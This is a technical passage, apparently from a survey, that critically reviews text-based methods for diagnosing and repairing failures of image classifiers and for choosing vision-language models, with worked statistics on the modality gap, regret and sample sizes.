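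Removing the failing groups from the validation set didn't lower LaVMD's Waterbirds score, as the earlier comparison with Domino showed. But the adapter was apparently trained on the Waterbirds training set, where about 5% of the pictures belong to those groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how LaVMD performs when no pictures of the failure are available.

### How a biased adapter could mislead the tester

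Training the adapter on the classifier's own biased pictures carries another risk. Suppose a classifier ignores backgrounds completely, and one of its features is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. CLIP encodes the place exactly, as $p = +1$ for water and −1 for land, but encodes the bird as a noisy number $u$, which has the right average and a noise variance of 0.25. If bird and place match in 95% of the pictures and both types of bird are equally common, the best linear prediction of the classifier's feature is

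$$0.43\,u + 0.51\,p.$$

The place gets the larger weight because it reliably indicates the bird in these pictures. For a typical waterbird on land, the prediction is 0.43 − 0.51 = −0.08, so the proxy slightly favours landbird. A tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on backgrounds, when only the adapter does.

Jiang and colleagues' classifiers really were biased, so their experiments couldn't reveal this kind of false alarm. A useful control would be to run LaVMD on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds, using an adapter trained on the biased pictures. Training the adapter on a broad collection such as ImageNet should reduce the risk, because birds and backgrounds are less correlated there.

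### Whether a linear map is enough

Moayeri and colleagues find linear maps surprisingly effective, while Jiang and colleagues conclude that a linear map can't align the two spaces. Jiang and colleagues' evidence is the discrepancy between the proxy and the real classifier. For each group, they take the difference between the proxy's accuracy and the classifier's accuracy on pictures, ignore the sign, and average over the groups. The figures are in percentage points:

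| Proxy's input | Hidden layers in the adapter | Centred | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | None (linear) | Yes | 40.3 | 29.3 | 64.8 |
| Sentences | One | No | 5.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| Sentences | One | Yes | 6.4 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Sentences | Two | No | 10.6 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| Sentences | Two | Yes | 11.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 |
| Pictures | Two | Not stated | 5.4 | 4.7 | 8.2 |

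Moayeri and colleagues mostly tested the opposite direction, mapping from the classifier to CLIP. When they mapped from CLIP to the classifier, they too found that linear maps preserved much less accuracy. They suggest that this is because CLIP's embeddings usually have fewer dimensions than the other network's features, which gives the map less information. This can't explain the LaVMD result, because Jiang and colleagues used a version of CLIP with 1,024 dimensions and a ResNet18 with 512.

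Differences between the networks may explain more. Moayeri and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and fitted the map to ImageNet pictures. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on tasks with as few as two classes, which can specialise the features. A ResNet's features also can't go below zero, so many stay near zero until a pattern appears and then rise. Reproducing that bend requires a nonlinear function, such as a perceptron.

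The test inputs also differed. Moayeri and colleagues tested their maps on images, while Jiang and colleagues report results for the linear adapter only on sentences. Without the adapter's results on images, it's unclear whether it failed to align the two image spaces or failed to carry over to text.

The size of the discrepancies suggests that the linear adapters hardly worked. On NICO++, a proxy that gave every sentence the same answer would be right for all groups of one class and wrong for all groups of the other five. Given the classifier's real accuracies, its discrepancy would be about 68 points. Always answering "dark hair" on CelebA would give about 30 points. Always answering "landbird" on Waterbirds would give about 40, if the classifier recognises 90% of waterbirds on water. The reported discrepancies are 65, 29 and 40. An adapter that Jiang and colleagues trained with another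 loss, KL divergence, also had a discrepancy of exactly 29.3 on CelebA pictures, as one would expect if both proxies always answered "dark hair".

The training procedure could cause a total failure. Moayeri and colleagues found that rescaling the features was crucial, because linear maps fit poorly when the vectors vary too little, but Jiang and colleagues don't mention rescaling. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against linear maps in general, but it shows that a tester should measure how well an adapter reproduces the classifier's outputs on pictures before using it on sentences.

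### Separating the adapter's error from the modality gap

A prediction from LaVMD can be wrong because the adapter misrepresents the classifier or because the sentence's embedding differs from the picture's. With a linear adapter $T(x) = Ax$, the two errors can be written separately. Let $x$ and $y$ be the centred embeddings of a picture and its caption, let $r = x - y$ be the pair-specific remainder, and let $w$ be the last layer's weights for a class. The difference between the proxy's score for the caption and the classifier's score for the picture is

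$$w \cdot Ay - w \cdot f(x) = w \cdot (Ax - f(x)) - w \cdot Ar.$$

The term with $Ax - f(x)$ is the adapter's error. A tester can measure it on any unlabelled pictures by comparing the proxy with the classifier. The term with $Ar$ comes from the modality gap, and the adapter can enlarge it if $A$ stretches the directions in which the caption and the picture differ. To measure this term, a tester needs pictures with captions.

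For the adapters with two hidden layers, we can use the table of discrepancies to roughly separate the error due to the adapter from the error due to using text. On NICO++, the proxy was off by 8.2 points on pictures and by 21.2 on centred sentences. If both figures come from the same adapter, switching from pictures to sentences added an error of between 13.0 and 29.4 points. The range for Waterbirds is 5.9 to 16.7 points. So on NICO++ the text causes more of the error than the adapter does, though some of the text error may come from the content of the sentences, which name the class outright. On CelebA, the discrepancy was smaller on sentences (3.6) than on pictures (4.7), so the two errors may have partly cancelled out.

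Centring cut the discrepancy sharply for the two-layer adapter on CelebA and moderately on NICO++, but slightly increased it in the other four cases. The best results, about 5, 4 and 18 points, come from different settings, and Jiang and colleagues could identify these settings only because they knew the classifier's accuracy on every group. A tester without labelled groups might pick the one-layer adapter for CelebA and be off by 21 points instead of 4.

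Such errors matter more when the failure is small. On Waterbirds, a discrepancy of 5 points is small compared with a group accuracy of 40%. On NICO++, the classifier's accuracy drops by about 12 points in unusual contexts, which is less than the best adapter's average error of 17.6 points. LaVMD can still rank a harmful context near the top there, but its predicted accuracy for that context is too imprecise to show whether the classifier fails.

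## Estimating overall accuracy and choosing a model from class names

A developer may need to choose among zero-shot classifiers and estimate their overall accuracy before having any images. Class names are enough to set up a CLIP-like model as a classifier, but comparing models normally requires labelled images. Zohar and colleagues call the task of comparing models without them language-only vision model selection, or LOVM. A method receives the class names and a few words about the task and the type of image, such as "classification" and "satellite images". It must then rank the candidate models and predict each one's accuracy.

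### Captions as test images

The method that Zohar and colleagues propose, which later papers call ModelGPT, uses the GPT-3.5 captions described earlier as stand-ins for photographs. It calculates six scores from each model's text embeddings. Two are the zero-shot classifier's accuracy and F1 on the captions. The other four describe how the model arranges its text embeddings. One of them measures how well the model separates the classes. If $t_j$ is the text embedding of class $j$ and there are $C$ classes, then

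$$\phi = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} \max_{c \neq j} \cos(t_j, t_c)$$

is the average similarity between a class and its closest rival. A high value means that the classes are hard to tell apart. The remaining three scores are the captions' similarity to their own class, their similarity to the nearest wrong class, and the similarity of class names to their synonyms.

A linear regression then predicts the accuracy as $w \cdot s + b$, where $s$ is the list of scores. Zohar and colleagues fitted $w$ and $b$ on the other datasets, for which they had measured accuracy on photographs. The list can also include the model's ImageNet accuracy, as a general measure of its quality.

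On many datasets, models classified nearly all the captions correctly, so caption accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. Zohar and colleagues therefore added random noise to the caption embeddings, and the two accuracies matched best when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. If that applies to each coordinate, the noise in a 512-dimensional space has a length of about 2.3, more than twice the length of the embedding. With so much noise, the test probably depends more on how far apart the classes are than on what the captions describe.

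The table shows results for 35 models and 23 datasets, with accuracy averaged over classes:

| Scores used | Share of the true top five found | Average error in predicted accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 50.4% | 22.8 |
| Caption accuracy and F1 | 25.2% | 18.2 |
| Arrangement of text embeddings | 27.0% | 14.5 |
| Both kinds of text score | 26.1% | 14.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy and both kinds of text score | 53.9% | 14.5 |

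Text helps to predict accuracy, while ranking models relies mostly on their ImageNet results. Zohar and colleagues suggest that predicting accuracy mainly requires estimating how hard the dataset is. The class names give some indication of this, because closely related classes are harder to separate. But a hard dataset is hard for every model, so its difficulty doesn't show which model to choose.

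The 22.8-point error is a weak baseline because it comes from using a model's ImageNet accuracy to predict its accuracy on every other dataset. Guessing the average accuracy would be a fairer comparison. Zohar and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.55 for their predictions, so their typical error is about two thirds of the error from guessing the average ($\sqrt{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.67$).

The errors also vary widely between datasets. With all the scores, the prediction was off by 46 points on a dataset of flowers and by 44 on one for identifying the country a photograph comes from, but by one point on satellite images. An error of one point is hard to believe for 35 very different models. Perhaps overestimates for some models cancelled out underestimates for others before the averaging. In that case, the error for a single model would usually be larger than 14.5 points.

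### Borrowing the gap from known classes

Yi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, give the modality gap as one reason captions are unreliable substitutes for photographs. They also describe a "capability gap", meaning that a model that performs well overall may perform poorly on a particular dataset. Across 23 datasets, a model's best and worst ranks among the 43 models differed by 38.86 places on average.

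That figure exaggerates the problem because it depends only on the two datasets where each model ranks highest and lowest. Shuffling the models at random for each dataset would give a difference of about 39 places between a model's best and worst rank, but the real rankings are far from random. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy finds 44% of the true top five, compared with 12% by chance.

Yi and colleagues' method, SWAB, estimates both gaps from known classes, for which labelled photographs exist:

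1. A text-only encoder embeds the names of the known classes and the target classes. Linking two classes costs less when their names are more similar.
2. Optimal transport, a method for moving quantities at the lowest total cost, links the two lists. Each of the $k_S$ known classes sends out a weight of $1/k_S$, and each of the $k_T$ target classes receives $1/k_T$. A target class such as "husky" should get most of its weight from other dogs.
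3. For each model and known class, SWAB subtracts the embedding of the class name from the average image embedding. A weighted average of these differences gives an estimated gap for each target class, which SWAB adds to the captions of that class.
4. ModelGPT ranks the models using the shifted captions.
5. A weighted average of each model's ranks on the known classes gives a second ranking, and SWAB combines the two equally.

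The fifth step has a problem as Yi and colleagues print it. Let $r_i$ be a model's rank on known class $i$, and let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the weight that class $i$ sends to target class $j$. Averaging over the target classes gives

$$\frac{1}{k_T}\sum_j \sum_i \gamma_{ij}\, r_i = \frac{1}{k_T}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{k_S},$$

because the weights that leave each known class add up to $1/k_S$. The similarities between classes drop out, and the models end up in the same order as with a plain average of their ranks. Yi and colleagues nonetheless report that the weighted ranks found 51.3% of the top five and the plain average 44.3%, so their program presumably departs from the formula.

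The third step doesn't have this problem, and its results support the claim that the modality gap matters. When ModelGPT used only text scores, adding the estimated gaps raised the share of the top five models it found from 21.6% to 37.1%, still below the 44.3% found using ImageNet accuracy alone. The full methods also use ImageNet accuracy. With it, ModelGPT found 44.6% and SWAB found 50.4%.

They also scored 0.270 and 0.318 on Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In these studies, the correlation covers only the models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five.

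Unlabelled photographs from the target task appear to help much more than captions. In *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measure how closely images cluster around the class names and whether the distances between classes match in images and text. On 31 CLIP models and ten datasets, their method found 64% of the five most accurate models, compared with 24% for ModelGPT's caption scores. But the models it ranked first averaged 62% accuracy, only three points higher than the caption scores' first choices. The best possible choices would have averaged 66%.

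### Two leaks and a different measure

In October 2026, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues re-evaluated the text-based methods with the same 43 models in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* They found that information about the target dataset's results had leaked into the earlier tests in two ways. First, researchers chose which scores to feed into the regression by checking performance on all the datasets, including the target. Second, ImageNet was a target dataset even though ImageNet accuracy was an input.

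| | Original test | Both leaks removed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelGPT, share of top five found | 44.3% | 41.1% |
| ModelGPT, Kendall's correlation | 0.267 | 0.180 |
| SWAB, share of top five found | 50.4% | 47.4% |
| SWAB, Kendall's correlation | 0.320 | 0.283 |

On average, the scores fell by 14.3%. Ranking models by ImageNet accuracy naturally gives a perfect result when ImageNet is the target. Without ImageNet, this ranking finds 41.8% of the top five models, slightly more than ModelGPT.

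Kwon and colleagues also argue that these scores measure the wrong thing, because a developer will use only one model. They propose simple regret, the accuracy lost by following a method's first choice. If $a_t(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on task $t$, then

$$\text{regret}_t(m) = \max_u a_t(u) - a_t(m).$$

Suppose the five best models for a task score 80%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 70%. A method that ranks the 70% model first and the other four next has found all of the top five, but its regret is 10 points. If it instead ranks the 80% model first, followed by four poor models, its regret is zero even though it has found only one of the top five.

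SWAB had a similar result on a dataset of German traffic signs. It found three of the top five models and ranked those three correctly, but its first choice was 8.7 points less accurate than the best model.

Regret also suggests a way to choose a model without any text about the target: take the model with the lowest average regret on other tasks. Since the best accuracy on each task is the same whichever model we consider, this is simply the model with the highest average accuracy. The table compares it with the other methods on 22 target tasks:

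| Method | Uses text about the target | Mean regret (points) | Share of top five found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | No | 7.23 | 41.8% |
| Average rank on known classes | No | 7.35 | 41.8% |
| ModelGPT | Yes | 7.11 | 41.1% |
| SWAB | Yes | 7.39 | 47.4% |
| Average accuracy on other tasks | No | 5.83 | 31.8% |
| Average weighted by similarity to the target | Yes | 4.66 | 40.0% |

SWAB finds the most top-five models but has the highest regret. The captions made almost no difference to the final choice. ModelGPT picked the same model in 95% of its selections, and its regret is only 0.12 points lower than that of choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

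Nearly all of average accuracy's advantage over the earlier methods comes from one task, grading eye disease in retinal scans, where its regret was 20.6 points, compared with 49.8 for ModelGPT. Without this task, mean regret is 5.13 points for average accuracy and 5.08 for ModelGPT. The results therefore don't establish that average accuracy is better in general, but they give no reason to prefer captions either.

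### Text as a guide to similar tasks

The best method in the table uses text to decide how much each known task should count. Kwon and colleagues calculate the similarity $S(s)$ between the target and a known task $s$ as the average of up to three numbers:

- **Type of image.** A language model sorts the tasks into seven families, such as medical images and satellite images. The score is 1 for the same family and 0 otherwise.
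- **Class names.** A text encoder matches each class name in one task with the most similar name in the other.
- **Fineness of the classes.** Car models are closer together in meaning than "airplane" and "dog". The score compares the median distance between class names in the two tasks. Kwon and colleagues leave it out when the target's labels are counts, grades or similar.

Each known task has a weight proportional to $\exp(S(s)/\lambda)$. A small $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on the most similar tasks. Kwon and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing on the known tasks.

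For example, suppose model A has a regret of 2 points on pet photographs and 12 on tissue slides, while model B has 9 and 3. With equal weights, B is better because its average regret is 6 points and A's is 7. If the target is a set of horse photographs and pets get 80% of the weight, A's average falls to 4.0 and B's rises to 7.8, so the method picks A.

For the retinal scans, the method gave more than 99.99% of the weight to the only other medical task, detecting cancer in tissue slides, and chose a model with a regret of 2.2 points. That result may not reflect medical skill, since a model that nearly always answers "healthy" will score well if most of the scans are healthy. When Kwon and colleagues removed the tissue slides from the known tasks, the regret rose to 20.6, the same as for average accuracy.

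Without the retinal scans, the weighted method still has the lowest mean regret, but at 4.78 points it is only 0.3 points lower than ModelGPT's. The advantage is clearer when Kwon and colleagues divide each regret by the range of accuracies on that task, excluding unusually weak models. This gives 18.5% for the weighted method and 22.1% for ModelGPT.

The method is also sensitive to how it measures similarity. With class names alone, mean regret was 6.52, worse than counting all tasks equally. Using the mean distance between class names instead of the median raised mean regret from 4.66 to 7.74, higher than any in the table. Kwon and colleagues say they fixed their choices before the evaluation rather than picking the best version afterwards. But with only 22 tasks, choosing a different model for the retinal scans alone can move the average by more than two points.

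Matching tasks by their descriptions avoids the main difficulty with captions, the modality gap. ModelGPT uses a model's results on text to predict its results on photographs, so the gap can distort the prediction. In the weighted method, a separate language model and text encoder compare the tasks, and the candidate models don't process any text about the target. Every accuracy figure comes from real photographs, so the modality gap can't distort it, though an error in the matching can still lead to a bad choice.

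However, the weighted method needs results from a similar task, as the retinal scans show. It also only ranks models, so developers would still need labelled photographs to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

These findings don't carry over directly to DrML, which compares slices within one trained head. An error that affects all the sentences equally does little harm to that comparison, but choosing reliably between models depends on whether the error is the same for each model.

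A tester could still apply this idea to slices. If there are photographs of ducks in forests but none of gulls in forests, the error rate on the ducks is a reasonable first estimate for the gulls, and the tester needs text only to identify ducks as the closest match. This would not work if no photographs showed forests, in which case a sentence may be the only test available.

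## Checking a text diagnosis with images and repairing the classifier

When a classifier scores badly on sentences describing a slice, it may also fail on photographs of that slice. Only testing it on photographs can confirm this, though a handful may be enough if the predicted failure is large.

### How many images a check takes

The sentences about pink triangles suggested an accuracy of about 50%. If that were right, the chance of the head classifying ten pink triangles correctly in a row would be

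$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.001.$$

Ten correct answers would therefore refute the prediction. The tester can even allow one mistake, because a head with 50% accuracy gets nine or more right only 1.1% of the time. At the real accuracy of 98.6%, it does so 99% of the time. (If the 50% is really an average probability, the images only refute reading it as an accuracy.)

Ten images can also confirm a large failure. The head correctly classifies 32% of waterbirds on land, so it would get six or fewer of ten such images right 98% of the time. A head with 90% accuracy would do that badly only 1.3% of the time.

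Showing that a slice is safe takes more images. A head with 74% accuracy still has a 5% chance of classifying ten out of ten images correctly. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 images without a mistake, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$.

Small differences between groups are the expensive case. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies on two groups. The number of images needed from each is roughly

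$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For accuracies of 90% and 94%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900 + 0.0564)}{0.04^2} \approx 720.$$

The same formula gives these figures for other comparisons:

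| Comparison | Accuracies | Images per group |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-point difference | 80% and 90% | 200 |
| NICO++, unusual and usual contexts | 75.1% and 86.7% | 180 |
| FairFace, Black and White faces, measured on images | 90.0% and 96.0% | 280 |
| A four-point difference | 90% and 94% | 720 |
| FairFace, Black and White faces, predicted from text | 91.3% and 94.3% | 1,220 |

The two FairFace rows describe the same pair of groups. The sentences understated the difference between them, so a tester who used the sentences to plan the study would collect over four times as many faces as necessary. A tester needs fewer new images if one group is common. If accuracy on that group is already known from a large test set to be 94%, about 320 images of the rare group are enough to tell 90% from 94%.

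These figures are for a single comparison. A tester who checks twenty harmless slices at 5% significance should expect one false confirmation. Dividing the 5% by twenty makes this unlikely, but nearly doubles the number of images needed per slice. The images must also be independent, because ten frames of the same gull provide little more information than one.

### Retrieving images with the probe text

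Developers often have a large pool of photographs that nobody has sorted by attribute, and they can search it with CLIP. Jiang and colleagues embed a phrase such as "a photo of water", rank the images of one class by their similarity to it, and take the nearest ones (30 in an earlier version of their paper). They then compare the classifier's error rate on those images with its error rate on the whole class. Their images had class labels but no attribute labels. If the photographs had no labels at all, someone would also have to label the retrieved ones, which would take a few minutes for 30 images.

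Some attributes that LaVMD flagged did not have low accuracy on the retrieved images, and some of these mismatches could be due to chance. At 80% accuracy, a sample of 30 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The predicted gaps for "water", "landscape" and "sky" were 12 or 13 points, so a sample of this size can't reliably confirm or refute them.

Poor retrieval can also make a failure look milder than it is. On NICO++, even for the best-matching words, only 56% of LaVMD's top ten images showed the intended context. Suppose a classifier is 40% accurate in that context and 90% accurate elsewhere. Its accuracy on the retrieved images would be $0.56 \times 40 + 0.44 \times 90 \approx 62\%$, well above the 40% it achieves in the intended context.

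The more serious problem is that the same embedding space makes the prediction and selects the evidence. Take a linear head with weights $w$ and a probe text with centred embedding $y$. If the centred image embeddings follow a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, the images nearest to the text have an average score that exceeds the overall average by

$$k\,\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, y}{\sqrt{y^\top \Sigma\, y}},$$

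where $k$ is a positive number that grows as the tester retrieves a smaller share of the pool. If the images vary equally in every direction, this is proportional to $w \cdot y$, which is the head's own score for the sentence apart from the constant. A sentence that the head places towards "landbird" will then retrieve images that the head also places towards "landbird", even if the sentence is nonsense. Real image embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and LaVMD's classifier has its own features, so in practice the link is looser. It doesn't disappear, though.

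The errors found this way are real, but the check can't establish that the words describe them. The check can also miss errors. Because CLIP's text encoder barely registers negation, a search for "a gull with no water in view" may return gulls at sea. The head does well on those images, as it did on the sentence, so the check seems to confirm that it also does well on gulls on land.

The simplest remedy is for a person to look at the retrieved images and discard those that don't show the attribute. A better one is to find the images without CLIP, for instance by using the location where each photo was taken. The tester should also sample randomly from the matching images, because the nearest ones are the most typical examples and may be unusually easy or hard. None of this helps if the pool has no gulls in forests, because the search always returns the nearest images it has and the tester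 would get gulls in other places.

*GH-ESD* argues that a high error rate in a group may only reflect noisy grouping, so it offers a stricter test than comparing error rates. The test checks whether errors become more likely as images match the hypothesis more strongly. One version keeps a hypothesis only if the rank correlation between match and error is at least 0.5 and statistically significant. A tester could apply this to landbirds and water, ideally with people rating how much water each picture shows, since using CLIP's similarity scores would make the test circular again.

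### A checklist

The order below puts the cheap checks first, so that a test that can't work fails before anyone has collected many photographs.

1. **Measure transfer on a few captioned images from the task.** Write captions for about fifty photographs, in the style of the probe texts, and run the head on both the photographs and the captions. Compare the rate of agreement with chance: if 78% of both sets of answers are "landbird", two unrelated sets would still agree 66% of the time. Then subtract the logit for each caption from the logit for its photograph. The average of these differences is a shift that affects all sentences alike. Their spread shows how much of the pair-specific remainder lies in the direction the head uses. If the spread is larger than the differences between slices, single sentences are too noisy to rank, and only averages over many are worth reading.
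2. **Compare the rankings under several phrasings.** Correlations with real accuracy can depend heavily on wording, so a slice that ranks near the bottom under only one phrasing is a weak candidate.
3. **Include slices of known accuracy as controls.** Write sentences for slices that already have enough images, and see whether the text figures match. On Waterbirds, the two common groups would have passed: the text figures for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land were within 2.4 points of the real ones. On dSpritesV, a tester with some pictures of red triangles would have found 99.5% accuracy where the sentences gave 56.5%. That should have cast doubt on the similar figure for pink triangles. At least one control should be a known failure, because a test that calls everything safe would pass all the others.
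4. **Collect images for the top predictions.** Ten per slice is a reasonable start when the predicted accuracy is 50% or less. Nine or ten correct answers dismiss the prediction, six or fewer support it, and seven or eight call for more images. A few slices from the safe end of the ranking belong in the sample as well, since the ranking will miss some failures.

A whole classifier can serve as a control too. The earlier version of the LaVMD paper ran the method on a biased and a "fair" classifier for each dataset. The worst-scoring attributes no longer included words related to land or water for the fair Waterbirds classifier, and no longer pointed to gender for the fair CelebA classifier. This is some evidence that the method's findings don't simply come from bias in the images used to train the adapter. But Jiang and colleagues judged the lists by eye, and the fair CelebA classifier still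 had worst-scoring attributes, including "blue" and "smile". Some attributes will always rank worst, so one needs images or a threshold to conclude that nothing is wrong.

### Repair by training on sentences

If sentences can replace photographs for testing a classifier, they should also work as training data, so repairing the classifier with sentences is a further test of the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues wrote sentences for the error slices that DrML had found and continued training the head on the sentences' embeddings for ten passes, with the same settings as before. They kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out texts, so they chose it without using images.

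They compared the result with a head trained from scratch on all the sentences and with two methods that train on images. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the images it got wrong. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, for which it needs attribute labels on the training images. These are the accuracies on Waterbirds images:

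| Slice | Original | Repaired with text | Text only, from scratch | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 90.2% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

Both failing groups improved substantially, and the others hardly changed. Training on the failing slices for too long could have reversed the bias, because all the waterbirds in them appear on land and all the landbirds on water.

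Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms JTT and performs about as well as group DRO holds for landbirds on water but not for the worst group. Of the 133 waterbirds on land, the repaired head apparently got 74 right, JTT 78 and group DRO 98. The repair closed a little over half of the gap to group DRO, which uses attribute labels.

The text-only head got 75 right. It never learned from the biased photographs and needed no list of failing slices, yet it did as well on the worst group as the head that DrML diagnosed and repaired. So the rise from 32% to 56% shows that a head can learn from sentences to classify photographs, but most of that rise may have come from training on varied text of any kind. The repaired head did better on the other three groups, where it benefited from what it had learned from images.

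*Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) describes a method that doesn't require a list of failing slices. A language model writes descriptions of waterbirds, landbirds, landscapes and waterscapes, and the method pairs birds with backgrounds to produce the same number of texts for every combination. The user has to know that the background matters, but not which combinations fail.

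On FairFace, the repair changed very little. Accuracy on Black faces rose from 90.0% to 90.8%, and the gap with White faces narrowed from 6.0 to 5.5 points. The text-only head, which wasn't trained on the unbalanced photographs, scored 89.2% on Black faces and 94.2% on White faces, a gap of 5.0 points. So most of the gap probably doesn't come from the shortage of Black faces in the training photographs, which was the flaw the experiment deliberately introduced. CLIP's image embeddings may separate women from men less well for Black faces, in which case retraining the head on more sentences won't help much.

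Zhang and colleagues also claim that their method, unlike the two methods that train on images, can fix errors on unseen data. They report no repair results for dSpritesV, the dataset that would test this claim. There was almost nothing to repair for pink triangles.

### Repairing a separate network

LaVMD passes the sentences through CLIP's text encoder and the adapter, and trains the classifier's last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 40% to 74%, compared with 81% for fine-tuning on validation images. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 46 points, but average accuracy fell by 10.

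Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the application. Blond men make up about 1% of the CelebA images. In a set of 10,000 photographs, the repair would correct about 46 errors on photographs of blond men and add over a thousand errors on the other photographs.

These figures may look better than they should because of how the repaired models were chosen. Jiang and colleagues saved the ones with the best worst-group accuracy, but they don't say which images they measured it on. They mention the validation set only for the original classifier, which they chose by overall accuracy. If they used labelled validation images, the repair depended on the attribute labels that the method is supposed to do without. If they used the test images, the reported accuracy is too high. The earlier version gives some reason for concern, because its Waterbirds accuracies correspond to whole numbers of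 images out of 133, 466 or 467, the group sizes of the validation set, so those results seem to come from the same set used to choose the original model.

The earlier version also applied the text training to classifiers that other methods had already made more robust. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Starting classifier | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
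|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.1% | 78.3% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 76.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 77.4% | 82.6% | 90.7% | 88.4% |

A last layer trained from scratch on text reached 75.8% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on CelebA, close to the results in the first row. As with DrML, the repaired classifier performs much like one that learned from text alone. On CelebA, text made the two robust classifiers slightly worse, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the sentences.

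### Repair as evidence for the diagnosis

Research on retraining with images suggests why such repairs work so easily. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reset the last layer of trained networks and retrained it on images the networks had not seen. Retraining helped when the new images had a more even mix of groups than the training set, but not when the mix was the same. The experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from how features cluster during training. Two methods that don't require balanced groups also worked mainly because they weighted the data in a way that balanced the groups indirectly.

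The networks had evidently learned to detect both the bird and the background, and the last layer relied too much on the background. Almost any balanced data will correct that. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which helps explain why fine-tuning on it reached 81% without any diagnosis.

A successful repair, measured on images, is therefore evidence that the failing slice was real, since its accuracy was low and then rose. It is also evidence that the features contained enough information to classify the slice, and that the text embeddings carried some of that information across the modality gap in a form the last layer could use. But the repair doesn't show that the diagnosis found every failure or that its predicted accuracies were right. It doesn't even show that the diagnosis identified the right attribute, because sentences chosen for another reason might have balanced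 the data just as well. Nor does a repair that achieves little show that the classifier has no failing slice. On FairFace, accuracy on Black faces was lower, but training on sentences raised it by less than one point.

A control would make repair a much better test of the diagnosis. The tester would train one copy of the head on sentences from the slices that the diagnosis flagged, and another on the same number of sentences from randomly chosen slices, with the same balance of classes. If only the first copy improves on photographs of the flagged slices, the diagnosis contributed to the repair. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their closest equivalent is a text-only head, which did as well as the repaired head on the worst group.
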